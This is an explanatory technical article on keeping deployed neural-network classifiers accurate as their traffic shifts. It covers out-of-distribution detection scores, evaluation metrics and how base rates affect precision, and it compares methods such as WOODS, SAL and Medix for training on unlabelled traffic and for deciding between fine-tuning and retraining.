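# Fine-tuning or retraining a deployed classifier as its traffic changes

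## What changes after a classifier is deployed, and what can be updated?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by the animal in them, or computer files into malicious and harmless. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network gives the right answers on examples people have labelled. The weights then normally stay fixed while the classifier is used on inputs that nobody has labelled.

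A deployed classifier relies on new inputs resembling the ones it was trained on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this can fail. The training data may have been an unrepresentative sample. Conditions may have changed since training, as when a changing climate and the spread of renewable energy make models of electricity demand less accurate. Or an input may belong to none of the classifier's classes. The paper's example is a network trained on dogs and cats that is shown a fox. The network has no output for foxes, so it will label the fox a dog or a cat, possibly with high confidence.

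An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the labelled training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it doesn't, usually because it belongs to none of the known classes. The distinction depends partly on the user's aim. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an example of a known class from a new source is ID when the aim is to spot new classes, but OOD when the aim is to spot new sources.

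The unlabelled inputs that reach a working classifier are its traffic, and traffic has an attraction for anyone who wants to improve the model. Before deployment, nobody knows which foreign inputs will turn up. Afterwards they arrive by themselves, as Sricharan, Saketh and Srivastava (2018), in *Improving robustness of classifiers by training against live traffic*, observed. The catch is that they arrive unmarked, among an unknown number of ordinary ID inputs. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, describe this as a mixture:

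P_traffic = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

P_in is the distribution of ID inputs, P_out is the distribution of OOD inputs, and π is the OOD share, the fraction of traffic that is OOD. One can model each input as a draw from P_out with probability π and from P_in otherwise. The classifier's owner sees the input but not which distribution it came from.

### Three quantities that can move

The formula has three ingredients, and each can change without the others.

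The share π can rise or fall while the inputs in each class look the same as before, as when a fox population grows or a spam campaign doubles in size. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) gives a formal version in which the class proportions change and a new class may appear, but the distribution of inputs within each known class stays the same.

The distribution of OOD inputs, P_out, can change. For example, the OOD inputs might be foxes one month and badgers the next. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call the traffic stationary when the OOD inputs at test time follow the same distribution as those in the training traffic, and non-stationary when they don't. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) note in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* that a small set of OOD examples collected in advance cannot guarantee a detector's future error rate,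 because later OOD inputs may be of a different kind.

Finally, the ID data can change. The classes stay the same but their members look different, as with dogs in raincoats or photographs from a noisier camera. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) calls this "background shift" to distinguish it from the arrival of a new class. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) adds a component for it to the traffic formula. In one of its experiments, half of the traffic is images of known classes with added noise, a tenth is images of unknown classes, and the rest is ordinary ID data.

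The right response to an unfamiliar input depends on whether it belongs to one of the classifier's existing classes. A classifier with a class for dogs but none for foxes should still label a grainy picture of a dog as a dog, but it should give a fox no label. Updating it to reject every unfamiliar input will make it reject grainy dogs, while updating it to fit every unfamiliar input into an existing class will make it mislabel foxes.

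### How a detector decides

A detector computes an out-of-distribution (OOD) score for each input and flags the input as OOD if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the classifier's label stands. Many scores need no extra training because they use what the classifier already produces.

For each input, the network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability. If it is low, the input is suspect. (As an OOD score one takes its negative, so that higher means more foreign.)

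The probability a classifier assigns to its prediction is a poor guide if taken at face value, but a detector can still use it because it only needs the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it named a digit with an average confidence of 91%. Real digits mostly got even higher confidence. When one noise image was compared with one real digit, the digit scored higher about 90% of the time.

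The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, skips the division. For logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) it is

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

where T is a temperature setting, here 1. Large logits give low energy, and training tends to push the energy of ID inputs down, so high energy is a sign of an OOD input.

Two inputs with logits (10, 0, 0) and (20, 10, 10) have identical softmax probabilities, about 0.9999 for the first class, because the division cancels any amount added equally to every logit. Their energies differ, at about −10 and −20. Liu and colleagues show the same thing with real images. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. The network gave a CIFAR-10 image a maximum probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number, from a different dataset,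 0.99. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which leaves much more room for a threshold.

Neither score measures whether an input came from the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that scores like these detect unconfident predictions or unusual internal features, which makes some errors unavoidable. For example, if a fox activates all the network's dog features, it will get the same score as a dog, and no threshold can separate the two.

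Practitioners usually set the threshold by scoring labelled in-distribution (ID) examples kept out of training and choosing the value at which 95% of them pass. This requires no out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, but it does not guarantee that few OOD inputs will pass too. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that between 32% and 91% of OOD inputs pass in OpenOOD, a standard benchmark collection, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

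### The measures, and a trap in their names

Four numbers describe a classifier with a detector attached:

- **ID accuracy** is the share of ID inputs that the classifier puts in the right class.
- **FPR95** is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better.
- **AUROC** is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. A coin toss achieves 0.5, and perfect separation 1.
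- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags. With a threshold set as above it starts at 5%, and it can drift from there if the ID data change.

A good value on one of these measures guarantees little about the others. In a test on synthetic graphs, Cai and colleagues had a classifier with an ID accuracy of 98.4% whose energy score reached an AUROC of only 0.61 against a new class and let through about 90% of that class's members. The two detection measures can also change by different amounts, or in opposite directions, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold and FPR95 uses only one. When Liu and colleagues replaced the maximum softmax probability with energy on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over six foreign datasets fell from 51% to 33%, while AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. On one of the six, a dataset of textures, FPR95 improved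 but AUROC got worse.

Papers use "false positive rate" in two ways, sometimes under the same label, "FPR95". If in-distribution (ID) is the positive class, a false positive is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input that the detector accepts. If OOD is the positive class, a false positive is an ID input that the detector flags. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complain that studies cite one another while switching between the two meanings without saying so. Liu and colleagues count accepted OOD inputs, while *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which they build on, counts ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. Both meanings were still in use in 2026, when *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* used the first and *Evaluating Epistemic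 Uncertainty* used the second.

The difference can be large. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ID inputs, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for OOD inputs. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs sits at 1.64 and lets through 25% of OOD inputs. A threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs sits at −0.29 and flags 61% of ID inputs. Someone could correctly report this detector's "FPR95" as either 25% or 61%. AUROC is 0.91 either way, since swapping the names of the classes does not change which of two inputs scores higher.

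### The same detector on a quiet day and a busy one

None of the four measures depends on π, because each is computed from ID inputs alone, OOD inputs alone, or pairs with one of each. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) states that if only the shares of ID and OOD inputs change, the scores within each group keep the same distribution. So a detector can have the same benchmark results on two days and produce very different sets of flagged inputs.

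Take one that flags 90% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs, with 10,000 inputs a day. At π = 0.01, the traffic holds 100 OOD and 9,900 ID inputs. The detector flags 90 of the former and 495 of the latter, 585 in all, and only about 15% of these are really OOD. At π = 0.5 there are 5,000 of each. It flags 4,500 and 250, and now about 95% of the 4,750 flags are right. In general, with detection rate d and false-alarm rate a, the share of flags that are correct (the precision) is

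πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates the precision of detectors of AI-generated images when 1% of images are synthetic. A single detector reaches 57%, but a combination of several reaches 13% because its false-alarm rate is more than nine times as high.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had a rare chance to check the formula against an independent record. Their detector searched stock-index futures prices for the sudden moves that follow official economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates and compared its finds with the official calendar. In the first set, every date had a real announcement, and none of the finds were false. In the second, 82% of dates had one, and 9% of the finds were false. In the third, about 10% of dates had one, and 82% of the finds were false. Averaging the precision on the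 first two sets would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third. The actual precision was 18.3%, and the formula, given the detector's error rates, predicted 17.7%.

If flagged inputs only go to a human reviewer, low precision wastes the reviewer's time. It does more harm if they become training data. On the quiet day above, saving the 585 flagged inputs as examples of "foreign" would train the model to reject 495 ordinary ones. Those 495 are the 5% of ID inputs that the current model scored as most unusual, not a random sample, so the errors all push the model in the same direction. Huang and colleagues make this point about their own data, saying that the false items formed a second signal, shaped largely by the detector's acceptance rule, and that nobody could have identified them from the dataset alone.

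The accepted pile, by contrast, is much less clean on the busy day. On the quiet day, 10 of its 9,415 inputs are OOD, or about 0.1%. On the busy day, 500 of 5,250 are, or nearly 10%. If the model trains on labels it assigned itself (self-labelling), those 500 foxes enter the next training set labelled as dogs or cats.

You also can't tell which day it is from the number of flags. The 585 flags could come from π = 0.01 with the detector working as designed. They could also come from π = 0.05 and a new kind of OOD input of which the detector catches only 22% (110 correct flags and 475 false alarms). Or there might be no OOD inputs, and drift in the ID data might have raised the false-alarm rate to 5.85%. The detector is as good as it was only in the first case. Relatedly, *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* proves that conditions sufficient to identify a new class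 when only class proportions change are not sufficient when the known classes also shift.

### What the owner can do

The options differ in what they alter and in what someone has to keep on disk.

| Choice | Data to store | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | None for training | None |
| Move only the threshold | Recent scores, with labels saying which inputs were ID or OOD | None |
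| Incremental update without replay | New traffic only | Some or all, starting from their current values |
| Incremental update with replay | New traffic and a stock of older examples | Some or all, starting from their current values |
| Retrain from scratch | All the older data worth keeping, and the new traffic | All, starting from fresh values |

Leaving the model alone is defensible if only π has changed, because its ID accuracy, AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. The best threshold may still be different, because a false-alarm rate that is tolerable when half the traffic is foreign can produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle when only 1% is.

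Moving the threshold trades missed OOD inputs against false alarms. Vishwakarma and colleagues adjust it using human checks of every flagged input and a small random sample of the accepted ones, which include any missed OOD inputs. The system gives each miss found in the sample extra weight to account for the accepted inputs that nobody checked. It then picks the most permissive threshold at which the estimated share of OOD inputs getting through, plus a safety margin, stays below a limit such as 5%. At the start, the margin is too wide for any threshold to qualify, so people check every input. This period lasts longer when OOD inputs are rarer.

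A threshold set this way, using human-checked inputs, depends only on P_out, while the usual threshold, set on ID data, depends only on P_in. Either can therefore become outdated without any sign in the data used to set it. This can happen to the usual threshold when new foreign inputs arrive, and to the human-checked one when the known classes drift and false alarms increase. No threshold can separate known from foreign inputs whose scores overlap, so separating them requires changing the score itself.

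ASAT, from Yamada and colleagues, relearns the scoring function as well as the threshold. It keeps a fixed set of ID examples and every OOD input that a person has confirmed. Once enough new confirmed OOD inputs have accumulated, it learns a new scoring function and adopts it only if it accepts clearly more ID inputs than the old one.

An incremental update, also called a warm start or fine-tuning, continues training from the current weights. The simplest version trains only on recent data. The risk is forgetting, which means the model loses performance it had before the update. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) treats forgetting as one of the central problems of models that learn continuously. The obvious precaution is replay, which mixes stored older examples into the update. The method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues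 fits this description. It starts from the deployed network and trains on unlabelled traffic together with labelled ID examples, so whoever runs the update must still have those examples and be allowed to use them.

Retraining from scratch, or a cold start, discards the current weights and trains a new model on all the data kept. There is no forgetting in the strict sense because no old weights are carried over, but the new model can't learn from data that has since been deleted. Retraining usually takes more computing than fine-tuning. The time it takes also matters because, as *When to Retrain* (2026) stresses, the stale model keeps serving traffic until its replacement is ready.

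Changing the weights changes the scores, so a threshold chosen for the old scores no longer has a known error rate. Cai and colleagues advise reassessing the threshold whenever an update alters the scoring rule. In the version of ASAT with a mathematical guarantee, the estimate of how many OOD inputs get through uses only inputs collected after the current scoring function was trained. An owner who updates the model every week therefore needs a supply of labelled ID examples that have not been used for training.

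## How can unlabelled traffic be used for training?

Given a clean collection of OOD inputs, one can train the network to predict the right class for labelled ID inputs and to spread its probability evenly over all the classes for OOD inputs. If the classes are ten animals other than foxes, a fox then gets about 10% for each, and its low maximum softmax probability marks it as OOD. Sricharan and colleagues cite earlier work in which this method detected OOD inputs with over 99% accuracy on a test set that was half ID and half OOD.

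Traffic contains the right OOD inputs, but applying the recipe to all of it teaches the network to doubt ID inputs as well. The arithmetic is easiest to see when the traffic happens to be entirely ID. On a labelled input the loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the right class. On an unlabelled one it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution, which is zero for an even spread and grows as the prediction becomes more confident. For K classes,

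KL(uniform ‖ p) = −log K − (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

Both sets contain the same kinds of picture, so the two losses push the network's outputs in opposite directions. With ten classes and equal weights, the sum of the losses is smallest when the network gives the right class 55% and each of the others 5%. The right class still has the highest probability, but by a smaller margin, so a smaller error can make the network choose the wrong class.

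Sricharan and colleagues measured the damage on CIFAR using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which measures how well the network classifies in-distribution (ID) inputs and is 1 for a perfect classifier. When all the traffic was ID and every input received the full penalty, AUPR fell from 0.877 to 0.792. Reducing the penalty's weight to 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 gave much the same results.

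### A penalty that fades with confidence

Their answer, in 2018, was to let the weight of the penalty vary from input to input:

L = E_in[−log p(y|x)] + E_traffic[β(x) · KL(uniform ‖ p(·|x))]

Ideally, the weight β(x) would be 1 for out-of-distribution inputs and 0 for in-distribution ones, but setting it that way would require the detector that the method is meant to build. The method instead uses a rough substitute, computing β(x) from the maximum softmax probability, m(x), so that the weight falls as confidence rises.

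The formula in the paper is ambiguous. It reads 1 − 2(sigmoid(γ(m) − 0.5)), where the sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and γ controls how fast the weight falls. Taken literally, with the paper's γ = 10, this gives a negative weight even for a uniform ten-class prediction, which would reward the network for being confident. The sensible reading is

β(x) = 1 − 2(sigmoid(γm(x)) − 0.5)

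At γ = 10, the weight is 0.54 for a uniform prediction, 0.09 at 30% confidence, 0.013 at 50% and about 0.0001 at 100%.

The program recomputes β(x) on every pass because the network's confidence changes during training. It treats β(x) as a constant when calculating weight updates. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, which is the opposite of the aim. Sricharan and colleagues recommend setting γ to the lowest value that doesn't hurt performance on a small held-out set of ID examples, which requires no labelled OOD inputs.

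The adaptive penalty did almost no harm on all-ID traffic, where AUPR was 0.873 for CIFAR. When half the traffic was CIFAR and half was photographs of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN, detection accuracy rose from 0.680 to 0.999. That equals the score of an "oracle" that knew which traffic inputs were OOD and penalised only those. With the roles of the datasets swapped, accuracy rose from 0.780 to 0.997, against 0.998 for the oracle. A rival method that trained on artificial outliers made by a generative network reached only 0.750 and 0.950. (These networks had the penalty from the start of training. Sricharan and colleagues tried fine-tuning an existing network separately.)

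This result is a little surprising, because a house number that the network calls a frog with 50% confidence gets only about 1% of the full penalty. The effect probably builds up, with each small penalty lowering the network's confidence and so raising the weight on the next pass, while the labelled examples keep the ID predictions stable. But the test was easy, because house numbers look nothing like frogs or ships, and an even mix supplies far more OOD inputs than many classifiers would see. An OOD input that the network misclassifies with near-total confidence still gets almost no penalty.

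### Accepting as little traffic as possible

The 2022 method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, called WOODS, doesn't try to guess which traffic inputs are OOD. It starts from what the owner wants, which is to accept as few OOD inputs as possible, subject to two limits:

- the detector flags at most a share α of ID inputs;
- the classifier's error on ID inputs stays below τ.

Nobody can compute the share of OOD inputs accepted without a clean OOD set, so WOODS minimises the share of all traffic accepted. This sounds like a recipe for rejecting everybody, but the limit on false alarms prevents that. The traffic formula gives

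share of traffic accepted = π · (share of OOD accepted) + (1 − π) · (1 − false-alarm rate)

If 10% of the traffic is OOD (π = 0.1) and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the ID inputs contribute 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 to the accepted share, whatever the detector does with the OOD inputs. The total is 0.905 if the detector accepts half of the OOD inputs and 0.865 if it accepts a tenth. Once the false-alarm rate has reached its limit, the detector can accept less traffic only by rejecting more OOD inputs. This works even if the owner doesn't know π.

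The guarantee that Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove is weaker when OOD inputs are rare. Its error due to limited data is divided by π, the fraction of traffic that is OOD, so that error is ten times as large at π = 0.01 as at π = 0.1. The guarantee also covers only two-class problems and depends on a measure of the network's flexibility. The researchers acknowledge that this measure tends to be useless for large networks, but suggest that weight decay, the classification task and starting from a trained network with a low learning rate all limit the network's flexibility in practice.

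The argument also depends on the ID part of the traffic matching the labelled ID data. If dogs in the traffic now wear raincoats but those in the labelled set don't, the false-alarm limit covers only dogs without raincoats. Rejecting dogs in raincoats would then reduce the accepted share just as well as rejecting foxes.

Training a network this way requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. WOODS uses the energy score with the threshold fixed at zero, and replaces the yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid curve that goes from "accept" to "flag" as the energy rises. For any input, the smooth versions of "accept" and "flag" add to 1, so the formula above still holds. Training has to move some energies a long way. The house number described earlier, for instance, had an energy of −7.11, well inside the accepting region.

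It remains to enforce the limits. A fixed penalty for breaking them would need the right weight, which nobody knows in advance. WOODS instead adapts the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique from optimisation that adjusts the weights as it goes. For each limit, let u be the amount by which the network exceeds it, which is negative if there is room to spare. The method adds this term to the loss:

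ψ(u) = λu + (ρ/2)u² if ρu + λ ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2ρ) otherwise

Here λ acts as a price for breaking the limit, and ρ makes large violations disproportionately expensive. When λ is zero, a limit with room to spare adds nothing to the loss. Training then goes as follows:

1. Start from the deployed network, and draw 128 labelled ID inputs and 128 traffic inputs.
2. Add up the smooth acceptance rate on the traffic and the terms for the two limits, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the total. Repeat this with new batches until the end of the pass.
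3. Measure both violations over the whole labelled set. Raise λ for a limit the network is breaking, in proportion to u, and lower it for one with room to spare.
4. If a violation is larger than 0.05, also multiply that limit's ρ by 1.1 or 1.5.
5. Begin the next pass. The experiments with matching OOD data used 100.

Suppose α is 0.05 and the smooth false-alarm rate is 0.12, so u = 0.07. With λ = 0 and ρ = 1, the penalty is about 0.002. If the violation persists and λ grows by u after each pass, λ reaches 0.7 after ten passes and the penalty rises to about 0.05, so training puts more weight on reducing the violation.

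Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, as the ID data. They used five OOD datasets in turn: house numbers, textures, scenes from a collection called Places365, and two versions of another scene collection, LSUN. For each one they built traffic with π = 0.1 and then tested on different images from the same OOD dataset. These were the averages:

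| Method | Average FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no training on traffic | 72.12% | 75.96% |
| Uniform-prediction penalty on all traffic | 18.89% | 71.65% |
| High-energy penalty on all traffic | 19.72% | 73.46% |
| WOODS | 11.53% | 74.79% |
| WOODS with a separate detector | 7.80% | 75.22% |

Even the naive penalties greatly improve detection of out-of-distribution inputs, although 90% of the inputs they treat as out-of-distribution are in-distribution (ID). But the uniform-prediction penalty lowers ID accuracy by more than four points, while WOODS lowers it by about one. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, accuracy stayed at 94.84% with WOODS, and the average false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95) was 3.77%.

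The separate detector is a small network that computes its own OOD score from the classifier's internal features. It does better here, but its scores are no better than chance until it is trained, whereas energy is a passable score before any training on traffic.

Results varied widely around these averages. On CIFAR-100, WOODS let through less than 1% of house numbers and of both kinds of LSUN scene, but 18% of textures and 38% of Places365. The averages are also for stationary traffic, which is the favourable case.

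### Filtering the traffic first

SAL, short for "separate and learn", picks out likely OOD inputs from the traffic before training the detector, whereas WOODS never decides whether a particular input is OOD. In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) pick out these inputs using gradients. The gradient of the loss on an input lists how much the loss changes per unit change in each weight, which shows how training on that input would alter the network. The idea is that a fox labelled "dog" would alter the network in an unusual way.

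SAL first trains a classifier on the labelled ID data and averages the gradients over those data, as a reference. It then gives each traffic input the label that the classifier predicts, computes the gradient with that label, and subtracts the reference. This leaves one vector per traffic input. Next it finds the direction v along which these vectors stretch out the most, known as the top singular vector. The score of an input is

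τ(x) = ⟨gradient(x) − reference, v⟩²

which is the squared length of its vector along that direction.

This might find OOD inputs even when they are rare. For example, suppose 900 ID inputs have vectors of length 0.1 in random directions, and 100 OOD inputs have vectors of length 2 that all point roughly the same way. The squared lengths add up to 400 for the OOD inputs and 9 for the ID inputs, so v lines up with the OOD vectors. Each OOD input then scores about 4, and each ID input scores at most about 0.01. If the OOD vectors pointed in many different directions, a single v would match them less well.

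SAL sets the cut-off so that about 95% of labelled in-distribution examples fall below it, and treats traffic inputs above it as candidate outliers. It then adds a small detector to the classifier and fine-tunes the whole network. The detector learns to separate the labelled in-distribution inputs from the candidates, while the classifier continues training on the labelled classes.

With predicted labels, the filter can miss inputs that the network confidently misclassifies, such as a fox it classifies as a dog. The gradient calculation starts from the difference between the network's probabilities and the label. If the label is the network's own prediction and the network gives it a probability of 99.99%, that difference is almost zero, and so is the gradient. Random labels don't solve the problem. In a test, using them raised average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 to 57%.

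#### What the proofs cover

Du and colleagues prove upper limits on the share of ID inputs the filter catches by mistake and the share of OOD inputs it misses. Given enough data, the limit on mistaken catches is small if a classifier can fit the ID data almost perfectly. The limit on misses is small if the average gradient on traffic also differs enough from the average on ID data. When the ID fit is nearly perfect, a difference of 1.011√π is enough. With textures as the OOD data and π = 0.5, this threshold was 0.71 and the measured difference was 2.49. They also prove that a detector trained on the filtered inputs then comes close to the best one possible.

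This condition is harder to meet when OOD inputs are rare. ID inputs add nothing to the difference between the averages, so the difference is roughly π times the gap between a typical OOD gradient and a typical ID one. The gap must therefore be at least 1.011/√π, which is 1.4 at π = 0.5, 3.2 at π = 0.1 and 10 at π = 0.01.

The "enough data" condition is also hard to meet, because the number of examples needed grows with the number of weights, and large networks often have more weights than training images. The theorems are a good reason to expect the filter to work, but they don't predict its error rate on a real network.

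#### How clean does the filtered set need to be?

With CIFAR-100 as ID data, textures as OOD data and π = 0.1, the filter missed 30% of the OOD inputs and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the ID ones. At those rates, it would flag 700 textures and 333 ordinary pictures in traffic of 10,000 inputs, so about a third of the flagged inputs would be ID. At π = 0.05, the filter's measured errors imply 315 textures and about 295 ordinary pictures, so nearly half would be ID.

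Yet the final detector was hardly worse, with an FPR95 on textures of 5.73% at π = 0.1 and 5.77% at π = 0.05. It was therefore much better than the filter that supplied its training data. One likely reason is that the 25,000 labelled ID images include many that resemble the ones the filter wrongly caught, and training on them counteracts those errors. No labelled ID images counteract what the detector learns from the textures. After learning from the textures the filter caught, the detector can also recognise many of those the filter missed.

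On CIFAR-100 with π = 0.1, SAL's FPR95 averaged 1.88% over the five OOD datasets. The largest gain was on Places365, where it let through 3.5% of images. Using the filter's score without further training gave an average of 33.6%, so most of the benefit comes from training on the candidates. The choice of filter still matters, since replacing it with an earlier score that measures only a gradient's size, not its direction, gave 23.8%.

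Du and colleagues compare SAL's 1.88% with 7.80% for the version of WOODS that uses a separate detector. The energy version of WOODS scored 11.53%. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, they instead use the energy version's 3.77%, although the version with the separate detector did better there too, at 2.76%. SAL's 0.71% is better than both.

SAL's ID accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 73.71%, about two points below the plain classifier's 75.96%. Du and colleagues attribute this to the plain classifier having labels for all 50,000 training images, while SAL had labels for only half and received the rest as unlabelled traffic. That is plausible, but because the two classifiers had different numbers of labels, we can't tell from this comparison how much the update itself lowers accuracy.

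Detection is much harder when the OOD inputs resemble the ID ones. With 50 of CIFAR-100's classes as ID data and the other 50 as OOD, FPR95 was 29.7% for SAL and 41.3% for WOODS, even though both detectors were trained on traffic containing the same kind of OOD inputs as the test. This test is closer to the problem of dogs and foxes than one that uses house numbers as OOD data.

### Medians instead of directions

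*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) keeps SAL's second stage but changes the filter to use a median, which is less sensitive to extreme values than a mean. For example, the numbers −1, 0, 1 and 50 have a mean of 12.5 but a median of 0.5. Medix takes the median of the traffic gradients separately for each weight, then measures the distance between the resulting vector and the average ID gradient. In a trial with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, this distance grew steadily as the researchers added images of house numbers.

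For each traffic input, the filter calculates how much closer the median would be to the in-distribution (ID) reference without that input. It removes the k inputs with the largest effect, recomputes the median, and repeats until further removals make little difference. The removed inputs become the candidate outliers. This process is slow. Filtering about 15,000 inputs took between 75 and 91 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

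Abbas and colleagues also prove limits on the filter's errors. As the traffic grows, and if OOD gradients are clearly separate from ID ones, these limits approach

share of ID inputs discarded ≤ π/(1 − π)

share of OOD inputs kept ≤ (1 − π)/(2π)

These limits are weak. At π = 0.1 the second limit is 4.5, or 450%, which rules out nothing. It is below 100% only when π is above one third, and the first limit is below 100% only when π is below one half, so they are both informative only when π is between those two values.

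The first limit doesn't depend on medians either. The theorem is about an ideal filter that keeps exactly as many inputs as there are ID inputs in the traffic. Such a filter discards one ID input for every OOD input it keeps, so it can't discard more ID inputs than there are OOD inputs. A filter that kept that many inputs at random would satisfy the same limit. An owner would need to know how many inputs are ID to build the ideal filter, and the theorem doesn't cover the step-by-step procedure that Medix uses.

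The evidence for Medix is therefore experimental, and most of the experiments used π = 0.5. On CIFAR-100, its average FPR95 was 5.42%, compared with 6.74% for WOODS. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.80% for Medix and 3.40% for WOODS. On ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 classes, the two methods were level on house numbers, but WOODS did better on textures, with 5.43% compared with 7.53% for Medix.

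These comparisons omit SAL, which is odd because Medix borrows SAL's second stage. The CIFAR-100 figures for the three rival methods that train on traffic are identical to those Du and colleagues published for π = 0.5. Their table also includes SAL, whose five results average 1.4%. On this evidence, SAL is the better filter for CIFAR-100, and the claim that Medix beats existing methods in every case doesn't hold.

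In one experiment, Abbas and colleagues kept the second stage of Medix but used a very simple filter, choosing candidates by low maximum softmax probability. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, FPR95 on house numbers was 35.4%, compared with 0.16% for Medix. They blame the ID inputs that got into the candidate set. Those inputs can't fully explain the gap, because applying the uniform-prediction penalty to all traffic, half of which was ID, gave an FPR95 of 2.86%. A better explanation may be that the filter leaves out every house number that the network mislabels with confidence, so the detector never trains on the OOD inputs that would help it most.

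Filtering and then training also works on data other than images. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) presents HaloScope, which treats a language model's unlabelled outputs as a mixture of truthful and invented statements. HaloScope uses the model's internal representations to estimate which outputs are truthful and which are invented, then trains a truthfulness classifier on the two estimated groups.

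### Choosing the settings without labelled OOD inputs

All these methods have settings, and some researchers chose them using information that a classifier's owner wouldn't have. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tuned WOODS on a validation set that included known OOD images. Abbas and colleagues picked Medix's settings to maximise OOD detection. One setting was k, the number of inputs removed at each step, which they chose from values between 4,000 and 20,000. The traffic contained at most 25,000 ID images and an equal number of OOD ones, so choosing k this way comes close to giving the filter the number of OOD images.

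Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe a way to do without such help, using the same formula that justifies their training objective. A developer trains several versions of the model, sets the usual 95% threshold for each on held-out ID inputs, and measures how much held-out traffic each one accepts. The version that accepts the least should be the best at rejecting OOD inputs.

How well this works depends on π, the fraction of traffic that is OOD. Suppose two versions both accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, but one accepts 10% of OOD inputs and the other 40%. At π = 0.1, they accept 86.5% and 89.5% of all traffic. With 10,000 held-out inputs, the sampling error in each figure is about 0.3 points, so the 3-point difference clearly shows which version is better. At π = 0.01, they accept 94.15% and 94.45%, a difference about as large as the sampling error. An owner with so few OOD inputs would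 need far more traffic to choose reliably, or would have to pay people to label some.

The traffic in these experiments was also artificial. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares detectors on photographs of plant diseases. It says WOODS makes the most realistic assumption of the methods it tests, because WOODS needs no labels on its traffic. But the researchers still made that traffic themselves, by combining spare plant photographs with images from ImageNet-O, a separate collection.

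The way unlabelled traffic is mixed in an experiment can make a method look better than it would in deployment. For WOODS, Katz-Samuels and colleagues drew a new batch of traffic at every step, taking each image from the OOD pool with probability π. A fixed log containing their 25,000 spare ID images at π = 0.1 would hold only about 2,800 OOD images, and the network would train on them repeatedly. Drawing new batches can supply many more distinct OOD images if the pool is large enough. An owner who trains repeatedly on last month's log should expect less variety than π suggests.

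## Does fine-tuning the old model do worse than training a new one?

Sricharan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a network on unlabelled traffic did slightly worse than training a new one with that traffic. Their ID data were CIFAR-10 images and their OOD data were SVHN house numbers. They trained one network on labelled ID images alone for 40 epochs (passes through the training data), then fine-tuned it for 5 more, using their adaptive penalty on traffic that was half ID and half OOD. They trained another network for 40 epochs with the traffic and the penalty from the start.

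| Network | AUPR on ID classes | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ID images only | 0.877 | 0.680 |
| ID images only, then 5 epochs with traffic | 0.865 | 0.995 |
| Traffic from the start | 0.873 | 0.999 |

Fine-tuning improved detection nearly as much as training a new network did, with an eighth of the epochs. The fine-tuned network made about five errors per thousand inputs, compared with one per thousand for the new network, and its AUPR was 0.008 lower. The AUPR gap is slightly uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports 0.876 for a network trained from scratch on half-and-half traffic, which would make the gap 0.011.

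Even this small loss may come from less training on traffic rather than from the old weights. The fine-tuned network trained on traffic for 5 epochs and the new one for 40. Fine-tuning for 40 epochs would have separated the two effects.

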